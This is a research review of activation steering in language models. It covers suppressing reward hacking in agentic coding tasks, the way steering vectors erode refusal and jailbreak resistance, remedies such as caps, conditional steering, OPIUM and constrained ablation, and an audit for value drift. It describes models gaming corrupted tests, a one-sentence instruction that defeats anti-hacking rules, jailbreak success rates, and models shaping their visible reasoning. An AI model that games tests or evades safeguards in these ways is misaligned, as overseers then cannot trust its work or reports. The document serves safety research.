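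Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it in Qwen3.5-27B. They used coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are deliberately corrupted so that an honest solution fails. The model reasoned and edited files for up to 120 turns per task.

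They found a hacking direction using sentences from earlier runs that a language model had labelled as hacking or as declining to hack. For each kind of sentence, they took the activations and subtracted the average activation over the rest of the same run. They averaged the results over runs, scaled the two resulting vectors to length 1, and subtracted the declining vector from the hacking vector. During new runs, they capped the component of the layer 35 activations along this direction, on reasoning tokens only.

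The researchers built two other vectors. They derived one from passages in which the model cited a set of written rules against reward hacking. Since a model seldom mentions such rules unprompted, they used a floor, raising the activation's component along this vector whenever it fell below a minimum. They found the other vector by optimisation, adjusting it until it made hacking sentences unlikely and honest ones likely.

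The table gives percentages for a selection of settings. Each figure comes from 60 runs, with 30 tasks attempted twice. The last column is for the original tasks, whose tests are correct:

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Hacking direction, addition at −6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
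| Rule-citing direction, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Rule-citing direction, addition at 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Optimised vector, addition at 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

The cap at −8 cut hacks from 16 to 2, a drop too large to explain by chance. The number of original tasks solved went from 45 to 46, but with so few runs, a modest loss of ability could go unnoticed. The 90% confidence interval for the capped solve rate runs from 67% to 84%.

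The results don't show that capping works better than addition. Simple addition along the same direction eliminated hacking in these runs and left the solve rate at 77%. For the rule-citing direction, addition worked clearly better than the floor. Meek and colleagues report that capping disturbs the activations less, relative to their natural spread, and argue that this should matter in long runs, where each intervention could cause a problem.

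Written rules in the prompt worked about as well as the cap, but they lost most of their effect when the user added one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests. Meek and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer steering, but they did not report giving a steered model the same instruction.

The vectors also worked outside coding, though less well. On 309 ordinary-language prompts, the unsteered model gamed the stated criteria 42% of the time. Adding the hacking direction at −24 lowered this to 28%. A version of the optimised vector suited to these prompts lowered it to 23% with a cap and to 6% with strong addition. However, strong addition also raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%, while the share with the cap was 3%.

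### Limits meant for reasoning

Both studies constrain conduct and show that it can change a great deal with little measurable loss of competence. A developer who wants to cap wordiness or doubt needs to know whether the cap would change conduct, and neither study provides that evidence. Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so their floor never acted on a chain of thought. Meek and colleagues did constrain the reasoning, but to make the model more honest about its code.

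The hacking direction from Meek and colleagues suggests that conduct and reasoning length may be linked. Passages in which the model declines to hack tend to come just before it submits its work. As Meek and colleagues point out, steering away from hacking therefore also moves the activations towards those of a model about to finish. Some of the drop in hacking could come from the model giving up sooner on an impossible task. Conversely, a vector that makes a model finish sooner could change how often it hacks.

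A constraint on reasoning could also act most strongly where a developer least wants it to. Suppose a team caps activations along a direction for doubt, using a limit set from maths problems. When the model refuses a plainly harmful request at once, its activations might never reach the limit. When it goes back and forth over whether to help with an ambiguous request, they might exceed the limit for many sentences. The cap would then hardly affect arithmetic but would suppress deliberation about harm. Nobody has tested this, and the effect would depend on whether the model represents doubt about a sum and doubt about a request along the same direction.

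### Where the limit falls

A constraint is selective only if it leaves ordinary activations unchanged. Anthropic describes activation capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. But Lu and colleagues set the limit at roughly the average activation for default answers, so many ordinary answers probably fall below it and have their activations raised slightly.

It is also unclear how much role-play the floor affects. The axis is defined so that the average default answer lies further towards the Assistant end than the average role. Yet three quarters of the sample lay above the 25th percentile, and the sample must have consisted largely of answers in character. This is hard to reconcile with a limit near the default average, unless many of the sampled answers barely took on their role.

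*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows, for honesty, that a badly placed limit can reduce competence. The paper compares uniform addition with two methods that change only activations below a threshold. One moves them to a target well inside the honest range, and the other reflects them to as far above the threshold as they were below it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the target method raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the reflection method raised it to 75.5%.

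Uniform addition reduced performance on all three general benchmarks, and the reflection method preserved it best. The target method also reduced Llama's general ability, because activations for neutral text lay near or below the honesty threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a target of 6, the target method would move an activation at 1.9 by 4.1, while full reflection would move it by 0.2 and a floor by 0.1. A slightly misplaced threshold therefore does less harm under reflection or a floor.

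### Unusual but legitimate behaviour

Even a well-placed limit only separates usual activations from unusual ones, and unusual behaviour can be good. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the default assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. A floor on the axis would therefore push both roles back towards the assistant about equally hard. Across all roles, the correlation between position on the axis and harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

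Fiction is an obvious case, since a floor might make a novelist's villain blander. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that the features separating the assistant from role-played characters may be partly the same as those separating it from a storyteller. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, steering towards an assistant feature gave "clear, neutral, practical advice", while steering away from it gave "creative, abstract, and whimsical" answers. None of the four benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used tests imaginative writing.

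Meek and colleagues found a related effect when they steered the model by addition as it wrote short stories. In each story, the main character faced a situation where an honest answer would have bad consequences. Steering towards hacking made the characters lie more often, and steering away made them lie somewhat less. This suggests that the hacking direction has something to do with honesty in general, although a character lying is not the same as the model lying, and a story may well need a character who lies. It is unknown whether a cap would have the same effect on stories.

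Writing in a language other than English may also count as unusual. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. They compared the model's default answers in each language with the limit that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English. Only the English average was above it. In the other 30 languages, the intervention would on average push even the assistant's ordinary answers, and it would generally push harder in languages with less text on the web.

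Yoo and colleagues measured positions without applying the floor, so they can't show whether the push does any harm. It might even help, since steering the model towards the Assistant end in nine languages reduced harmful answers to a persona jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%. Setting a separate limit for each language would make the floor act on fewer ordinary answers, but the direction may need changing too. The Swahili axis has a cosine similarity of 0.378 with the English one, so a push of length 1 along the English axis moves a Swahili answer 0.378 towards the Swahili assistant, and the rest of the push changes something else.

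## Applying or editing a vector so that it spares refusal

A cap or floor changes how far steering moves each activation. Developers can also choose which prompts receive a steering vector, or edit the vector to preserve refusal. Researchers have tested these remedies on ordinary chat models, so it is unknown how well they would protect a model that reasons before answering.

### Steering only on matching prompts

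A vector can't weaken the refusal of a request it never touches. Conditional steering exploits this by using a second vector to decide when to switch the first one on. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, computed a condition vector c from the difference between two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones. The steering rule is

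h' = h + f·αv

where f is 1 if the activation matches c closely enough and 0 otherwise. To measure the match, they take the part of h that lies along c and compute its cosine similarity with h itself. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), that part is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so steering switches on at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two kinds of prompt. Once a prompt matches, the vector acts on all the text that follows.

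Lee and colleagues designed this method to add refusals, with rules such as refusing every prompt that isn't about legal advice. A developer steering for shorter reasoning would instead switch the vector on only for maths problems.

Conditional steering depends on how accurately its condition identifies the prompts to steer. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a way to make three models refuse jailbreaks, and all three scored 0% on two maths tests. Without steering, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, had solved 45% and 81% of the problems. The researchers attribute the failure to the condition misclassifying maths problems as harmful requests. Yet the steered Llama still answered 90.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are worded to look dangerous, compared with 92.4% before steering. Checking only for false refusals on questions like these would therefore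 have missed the failure.

This result comes from researchers with a competing method, and better calibration might have prevented it. But Siu and colleagues also suspected that their condition switched on too often when they steered against bias. With a reasoning vector, the worse mistake would be applying it to a harmful request phrased as a calculation. The vector would then have all its usual side effects, because conditional steering doesn't change the vector.

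### Directions that ordinary prompts do not use

AlphaSteer avoids the yes-or-no decision by computing a different steering vector for each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. To keep Δh close to zero for harmless prompts, the researchers collect activations from many such prompts and find their null space, the set of directions along which these activations have no component. They make Δ act only on the part of an activation that lies in this space, then fit Δ to harmful prompts by least squares.

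For example, harmless prompts might give activations such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), whose third number is always zero. A matrix that uses only the third number returns zero for all of them, but if a harmful prompt gives (2, 1, 4), it can turn the 4 into a push towards refusal. Real activations are rarely exactly zero along any direction, so AlphaSteer treats the smallest components as zero, which means harmless prompts still get a slight push.

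Averaged over seven jailbreaks, the share of attacks that failed rose from 48.0% to 91.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.6% to 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.7% to 98.2% in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on the two maths tests changed by at most 3 points. Adding the plain refusal vector to every prompt also stopped nearly all the attacks, but Llama answered only 4.0% of the harmless XSTest questions.

To protect refusal from a reasoning vector, a developer would swap the roles in AlphaSteer's method, taking the null space from harmful prompts and fitting the matrix to maths problems. AlphaSteer's tests don't cover this use, which could fail in two ways. A new jailbreak could produce activations with components that none of the sampled prompts had, and the matrix might respond to those components. The matrix may also have too few directions left for detecting maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions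 at each layer, and every further kind of prompt that a developer wants to protect, such as questions that test honesty, uses up some of them.

### Safety examples in the vector's data

Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector entirely from harmless requests, and it had side effects. To remedy them, they tried building a vector from a mix of 50 harmless instructions with compliant answers and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. They call the resulting vector STEER-BIND and describe the test, which used only Llama-3-8B, as preliminary.

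On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate was 4% without steering, 36% with the compliance vector and 5% with STEER-BIND. Under an automated jailbreak, the rates were 73%, 93% and 76%.

A vector that did nothing would have produced almost equally good numbers. The compliance vector was meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but Llama-3 refused only 2 of 100 to begin with. The compliance vector lowered this to 0, and STEER-BIND lowered it to 1. A difference of one request can't show that STEER-BIND still has its intended effect, so it may spare refusal only because it is weak. A model with more false refusals, such as Gemma-7B with 18 in 100, would make a better test.

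### Matching a safer reference

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start from a finished steering vector and adjust it until the model behaves like the steered model on harmless prompts and like the unsteered model on harmful ones. If v_A is the original vector and z(v) is the activation a few layers after the steering layer, the adjusted vector v minimises

‖z(v) − z(v_A)‖² on harmless prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmful prompts

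where λ sets the weight of the second goal. The vector must keep its original length, since otherwise it could satisfy the second goal by shrinking. The comparison has to take place in a later layer because a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount where it enters. Any difference in its effect on the two kinds of prompt arises afterwards.

OPIUM needs only 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes. Aravindan and colleagues tested it on vectors for survival instinct and for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or shutdown. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corrigibility vector on its own raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. They report that OPIUM brought attack success below the unsteered level in every evaluation, but this holds only for its best settings. The rate was 26.6% when they compared activations at layer 24, 32.2% at layer 26, and 34.1% at the final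 layer, and they have no principled way to choose the layer. Giving more weight to the harmful prompts, by raising λ from 10 to 25 at the final layer, increased the rate from 33.1% to 34.7%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, tested OPIUM on two further models, using 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets and steering towards corrigibility. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

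| Model | Unsteered | Ordinary vector | OPIUM | Ordinary vector in a replaced layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4 | 45.9 | 38.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 12.3 |

OPIUM undid almost all of the rise in Llama, a model OPIUM's developers had also used, but only about 20% of it in the smaller Gemma model and 29% in the larger one. Different settings might have worked better on Gemma, but a developer can't assume that OPIUM will work on a new model.

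The last column shows Yu and colleagues' remedy, which changes the model instead of the vector. They replace the multilayer perceptron at the steering layer with a wider one in which few units are active at once. They train the replacement so that steering has its intended effect, harmful requests get the same answers under steering as from the original model, and nothing changes when steering is off. Then they compute an ordinary steering vector inside the new layer. This kept most of the corrigibility gain, and attack success stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered level or fell below it. However, the method requires training new weights, which steering was supposed to avoid, and they tested it only on corrigibility.

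The OPIUM paper describes a deeper problem with reference models. A vector that makes a model answer in another language should also make it refuse in that language. But the unsteered model refuses in English, so matching it on harmful prompts pulls the vector back towards English. A vector for terse reasoning could have the same problem if the unsteered model works out its refusals at length.

### Removing a learned component

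Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector v leaves most of the damage in place. Li and Kasneci therefore learn which direction, r̂, to remove, then rescale the result to the length of v. The corrected vector should keep its intended effect, leave the model's refusals of harmful requests unchanged, and not increase refusals of harmless ones. Each goal has its own loss, a number that training minimizes.

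The first and third losses need a measure of refusal that training can adjust smoothly. For each model, Li and Kasneci list words that often occur in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". They then compare two models' probabilities p and q for the words s on that list, R:

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

If the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the steered model gives it 0.4, that word adds 0.8 × log 2, or about 0.55. If the steered model gives it 0.9, the word adds about −0.09. Training therefore rewards a vector for making refusal of harmful requests more likely than it was without steering.

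The three losses are averages over prompts and tokens:

L_safety = average of D(unsteered, corrected) on harmful prompts

L_effect = average KL divergence between corrected and originally steered models on prompts about the trait

L_false = average of D(corrected, unsteered) on harmless prompts

The refusal losses cover the first four tokens of the answer and the effect loss covers 16. Li and Kasneci minimise L_safety while requiring L_effect to stay below a small tolerance ε_e and L_false below ε_f, which they set to 0. To do this, they combine everything into one expression:

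L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f)

Each training step changes r̂ to make this expression smaller, then updates the weights λ_e and λ_f:

λ_e ← max(0, λ_e + η(L_effect − ε_e))

λ_f ← max(0, λ_f + η(L_false − ε_f))

where η is a step size. This is a primal-dual method. While the correction costs too much of the intended effect, λ_e grows and the next steps pay more attention to that loss. Once the loss is within its tolerance, λ_e shrinks and safety gets more attention. For Qwen2.5-7B, λ_e started at 0.4, η was 0.25 and ε_e was 0.003. An effect loss of 0.043 would raise λ_e to 0.41. The method can't guarantee the best possible r̂, but in practice the weights settled down and the losses ended close to their limits.

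### Results of constrained ablation

The main experiments used vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. For training, Li and Kasneci left some of 1,844 harmful prompts plain and wrapped others in one of three jailbreaks. They tested on plain requests, the same three jailbreaks and three that the training had not included. The table gives attack success rates in percent at a strength of 1. The mean covers all traits and attacks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any combination:

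| Model | Mean: unsteered | Steered | Corrected | Worst case: unsteered | Steered | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 43.5 | 63.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 59.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 51.2 | 8.3 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst-case attack success rate rose by 20 percentage points, from 43.5% without steering to 63.5% with it. The paper's text describes this as an increase of more than 63%, but that figure is the final rate. Llama's worst-case rate rose by much more, from 4.7% to 51.2%.

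The correction also worked against the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Under AutoDAN, for example, the original vectors raised attack success on Qwen2.5-14B by 47.7 points at a strength of 1.5, while the corrected vectors raised it by 1.4. Li and Kasneci report that no corrected result was more than about 5 points above the unsteered level, but this holds only for averages over the three traits. For corrigibility alone, the corrected vector still raised attack success on Llama by 12.5 points under prefix injection at a strength of 1.5, compared with 47.2 for the original vector.

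GPT-4o scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. On average, the corrected vectors produced 105% of the original shift in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. The lowest result was about 75%, for positive steering in Qwen2.5-14B.

The original corrigibility vector reduced Llama's false refusals on harmless XSTest questions by 5.6 points, while Llama also answered more harmful requests. With the corrected vector, false refusals were only 1.8 points below the unsteered level. The other two traits followed the same pattern. This is consistent with steering making Llama less ready to refuse requests in general, and the correction making it more ready again. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, because the corrected vectors pushed attack success far below the unsteered level but raised false refusals by at most 1 point.

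### Whether the safety cost is separable

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to refusal comes from a part of the vector that can be removed without losing the useful part. Their results support the weaker claim that there is a vector that has nearly the same intended effect and harms refusal much less.

This is because removing one direction from v and restoring its length can produce any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away. For example, removing the first component of v = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 5) after rescaling. Removing the second gives (5, 0), which is at right angles to (0, 5). The training can therefore search half of all vectors of that length, so it resembles OPIUM, which searches for a new vector and is not presented as removing anything. A small angle between the original and corrected vectors would be better evidence for a distinct harmful part,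 because the correction would then have changed little else.

Li and Kasneci also dropped the constraints one at a time for Llama's corrigibility vector. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, with attack success and false refusals in percentage points and the trait on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Version | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
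| Full correction | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on loss of effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, the training found a vector that reversed the intended effect and made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests it would otherwise have answered. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusal. Both descriptions can be true if some vectors that restore refusal avoid these two problems but most do not.

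Once refusal is back to normal, reducing attack success further removes much of the steering effect. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-14B, the strictest tolerance kept 93% of the effect and brought attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered level. A tolerance ten times looser lowered attack success by another 1.3 points but kept only 40% of the effect.

The harmful part, if there is one, also differs between vectors. Within each model, the directions learned for the three traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. This reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points, whereas removing a direction learned for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A developer would therefore have to run the training for each new vector, which takes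 about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the smaller models. The sycophancy vector also shows that a vector can weaken refusal considerably while barely changing the trait it targets, since it raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on the 10-point scale.

None of the main traits concerns reasoning. The closest test used a vector for shorter answers in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector raised mean attack success by 8.0 points. With the correction, attack success fell to 12.3 points below the unsteered level, and the vector still shortened answers about as much. This is encouraging for vectors that shorten reasoning, but Qwen2.5-7B writes no separate chain of thought.

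### Side effects that survive the correction

Constrained ablation repairs the behavior that its loss functions measure. It restored most refusals but did not reduce the damage that steering did to arithmetic. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 1 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 to 6.8 points with the original vectors, depending on the trait, and by 6.2 to 7.2 points with the corrected ones.

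Shifts in honesty or preferences could survive in the same way. Li and Kasneci tested refusal, the intended traits and general ability, but not honesty or unrelated preferences. Their effect loss even makes such shifts harder to remove, because it penalizes the corrected model for departing from anything the originally steered model writes on prompts about the trait. If the original vector also made those answers less honest, the corrected vector has to reproduce most of that change too. OPIUM has the same problem because it copies the steered model's activations on harmless prompts.

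A model that reasons before answering would also need a different safety loss. Its first four tokens usually open a chain of thought, where words such as "cannot" are unlikely with or without steering. D would therefore be close to zero at those tokens even if the vector later removed every objection from the reasoning. Measuring refusal at the start of the final answer would be more accurate, but training would then have to account for the reasoning before it, which the vector also changes.

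## How to test an intervention for changed values

A developer who steers a model towards shorter reasoning can easily check that it still solves maths problems and still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. But a model can pass both checks and still have become much easier to jailbreak, as Goyal and Daumé found in four small open models (*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, 2026).

### Three kinds of specificity

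Goyal and Daumé split specificity into three kinds. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when the input changes, for example when an attacker adds a jailbreak. For an intervention meant to reduce false refusals, the three tests could use maths problems, plain harmful requests, and the same requests with a jailbreak in front.

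They steered the models with five methods. Four add a vector: the difference in means, the weights of a linear classifier, a vector trained to make the wanted answers more likely (SSV), and a combination of the last two approaches (ReFT-r1). The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, ablates a direction. For the robustness test, Goyal and Daumé put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests, which makes 2,500 attacks. The table gives results in percent for the difference in means, before and after steering. The safety scores come from a classifier that detects harmful text:

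| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. On plain harmful requests, the change in safety ranged from a 10-point loss to a 5-point gain. Scores on general knowledge and maths fell significantly only when SSV steered Qwen. Most of these vectors would therefore have passed the ordinary checks.

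Goyal and Daumé point out that jailbroken requests have activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages compliance with the harmless ones also affects the jailbroken ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the activation. The results are also consistent with the vector moving the refusal threshold, which would affect disguised requests more than plain ones. The study included no random vectors or tests of honesty, so its results can't rule out the other explanations.

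These vectors were meant to reduce refusals, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. In the second task, which was unrelated to refusal, Goyal and Daumé steered the models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Steering with the difference in means raised the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B followed the text from 35% to 52%. Its accuracy with no text barely changed, from 49% to 48%. But when the text was related to the question and didn't answer it, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. In one such case, the question was who won a basketball championship in 1994, and the text gave the winner in 1996.

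Accuracy with distracting texts fell in all 20 combinations here too. Steering had made the models defer to whatever text they were given. Such deference is useful only up to a point, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use this kind of excess to distinguish a propensity from a capability.

Goyal and Daumé also reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of fluency or general performance, two included a check of related behaviour (one only partial), and none included a test of robustness. Some later studies, including those by Li and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, do use jailbreaks.

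### Partial orthogonalisation

Of the five methods, only partial orthogonalisation has protection for refusal built into its formula. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It needs two directions: t, the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and f, the difference between wrongly refused and harmless requests. With t scaled to length 1, the method removes some of their overlap from f:

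w = f − λ(t·f)t

The number λ sets how much of f's component along t to remove. If t = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), then λ = 1 gives w = (0, 0.8), while λ = 0.5 gives w = (0.3, 0.8). The developer then scales w to length 1 and ablates it from the model's activations. With λ = 1, w is perpendicular to t, so the ablation leaves every activation's component along t unchanged at that layer.

Partial orthogonalisation helped only a little. Averaged over the four models, safety under jailbreaks fell by 14 points with it and by 19 with the difference in means. This fits the earlier finding that most of a vector's effect on refusal remains after researchers remove its overlap with the refusal direction.

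For the other four methods, Goyal and Daumé tried to protect refusal by adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples of wanted behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss under jailbreaks was 25 points with these examples and 28.5 without them. Xiong and colleagues relied on similar examples for STEER-BIND, so its good results on one model may not carry over to others.

### Capability budgets

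Deepanshu Raj, in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on damage before choosing a steering strength. He steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, which makes 56 cases. In each case he looked for the strength with the largest intended effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, he applied the budget to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. He then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. A setting survived if it still had its intended effect and stayed within the budget:

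| Budget | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rate at 1 point is misleadingly high because it excludes the 32 cases that had no usable setting. Of all 56 cases, only 9 (16%) ended with a vector that worked within the 1-point budget.

Some of the failures at the 1-point budget may be noise. Suppose a vector does no net harm on average but flips 4% of 1,500 answers, half of them from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1 point below the observed change. The vector would miss the budget about half the time.

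A budget protects only the abilities it covers. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, which the budget did not cover, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer could extend the budget to conduct, for instance by allowing at most a 3-point loss in refusal or honesty, but any behaviour left out would still be unprotected.

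The cosine between two steering vectors can't fill that gap, because it gives a hint about the direction of a side effect but almost no information about its size. Raj made 1,176 measurements of how steering one of seven behaviours affected the other six. The rank correlation between the cosine of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour was 0.29. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04.

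Multiple-choice tests can mislead as well. Raj had a language model score free-form answers from 0 to 4. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it, which looks more like damage to the model than control over hallucination.

### An audit for a reasoning vector

The procedure below combines checks from many studies. None of those studies ran all the checks on a vector meant to shorten or improve reasoning.

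1. Fix the deployed setting: the model version, system prompt, layer, strength, sampling method, steered tokens and any gate that switches steering on. Choose these on one set of prompts and test on another. Confirm that the vector has its intended effect and log when it is active.

2. Run every prompt with and without the vector, several times each. Add a third condition in which a written instruction asks for the same change in reasoning, since the practical alternative to steering is often a prompt.

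3. Sweep the strength from zero to well above the deployed value, and try the reversed vector too. A side effect may not grow steadily. Failure First, in an analysis of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an internal feature that promoted transgressive actions at low activation and suppressed them at high activation.

4. Repeat the main tests with random vectors of equal size, at the same layer and on the same tokens.

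5. Measure refusal, false refusal, honesty, sycophancy, moral judgement and forced-choice preferences. Include harmful requests near the refusal threshold. Swap the order and labels of answer options, so that a preference for the letter A doesn't look like a moral opinion. For preferences, use far more than the 40 control questions in Clark's study, and check whether choices stay consistent when the alternatives change.

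6. Inspect the reasoning as well as the answers. Count how often it mentions harm, doubt or a check, and score its safety separately. Then combine steered reasoning with an unsteered answer, and the reverse, to find out whether a side effect comes through the text.

7. Repeat the refusal and honesty tests under adversarial wording, including jailbreaks that nobody used to build or tune the vector. Test in other languages too.

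8. Run long tasks with tools, in which the model can cheat, exceed its permissions or do damage over many steps.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how steering compares with a written instruction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, they tested 23 methods of making two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. No activation steering method beat a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. In Gemma-2-2B, the best steering method raised the concept score by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but it also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48 on a similar scale, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. The prompt's advantage might not carry over to shortening reasoning, which is a different task from inserting concepts.

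The same study gives a reason to test other languages. A difference-in-means vector lowered relevance by 0.27 in English but by 0.61 on average in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

Tests of sycophancy should include users who are right. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered two models with anti-sycophancy vectors and tested them on 64 facts, each with one user who had the fact right and one who had it wrong. They scored each model in two ways, and all four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. In those three cases, steering may simply have made the model contradict people. A further test should present new evidence, as Ma and colleagues did.

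An innocent-looking chain of thought can't replace a test of what the model does, because some models have some ability to control what their reasoning contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at doing this.

### What random vectors can show

A random control vector of "equal size" can match the intervention in length or in how much it disturbs the model, as measured by KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The two differ because models respond more strongly along some directions than others, so a random vector of the same length may disturb the model much less than the intervention does. An audit should preferably use both kinds of control.

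Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random vectors matched to it by KL divergence. The random vectors averaged 26.5% of the real vector's effect, and none equalled it. However, vectors with a cosine of around 0.3 to the real one had about 73% of its effect. Beating random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that only the chosen direction works. This experiment covered one behaviour at one layer of one model.

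Shuffling the labels of the training pairs is another common control, but its results are easy to misread. A shuffled vector often points partly along the real vector or partly against it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Effects in opposite directions cancel when averaged, so a near-zero average doesn't mean that each shuffled vector had no effect. In Raj's study, the shuffled vectors' effects averaged close to zero, but in 30 of 109 settings the real vector's effect did not exceed the 97.5th percentile of theirs.

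### Telling the three explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts when steering makes a model refuse less. It too is a synthesis, and real results will often be mixed.

| Test | General damage | Moved refusal threshold | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal size | Cause similar changes | Cause much smaller changes | Cause much smaller changes |
| Harmless requests | More broken or mistaken answers | Fewer false refusals | No fixed prediction |
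| Honesty, dilemmas and preferences, with nothing to refuse | Scattered errors | Little change | A consistent shift that survives rewording |
| Reversed vector | Also weakens refusal | Strengthens refusal | Usually shifts conduct the other way |

Suppose a vector for brevity raises the attack success rate under jailbreaks from 20% to 35% and cuts false refusals from 12% to 6%. Random vectors raise attack success only to 23%, and the other tests show no change. Then the vector has most likely moved the model's refusal threshold. If random vectors had raised attack success to 34%, general damage would be the better explanation.

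Suppose the steered model also more often tells profitable lies and puts its own side's interests first in moral dilemmas. If these changes persist when the order of the options is swapped, and steering with random vectors doesn't cause them, they are evidence of value drift. A fall in honesty alone would be weaker evidence, and auditors should first check that the steered model still answers correctly when it has no incentive to lie.

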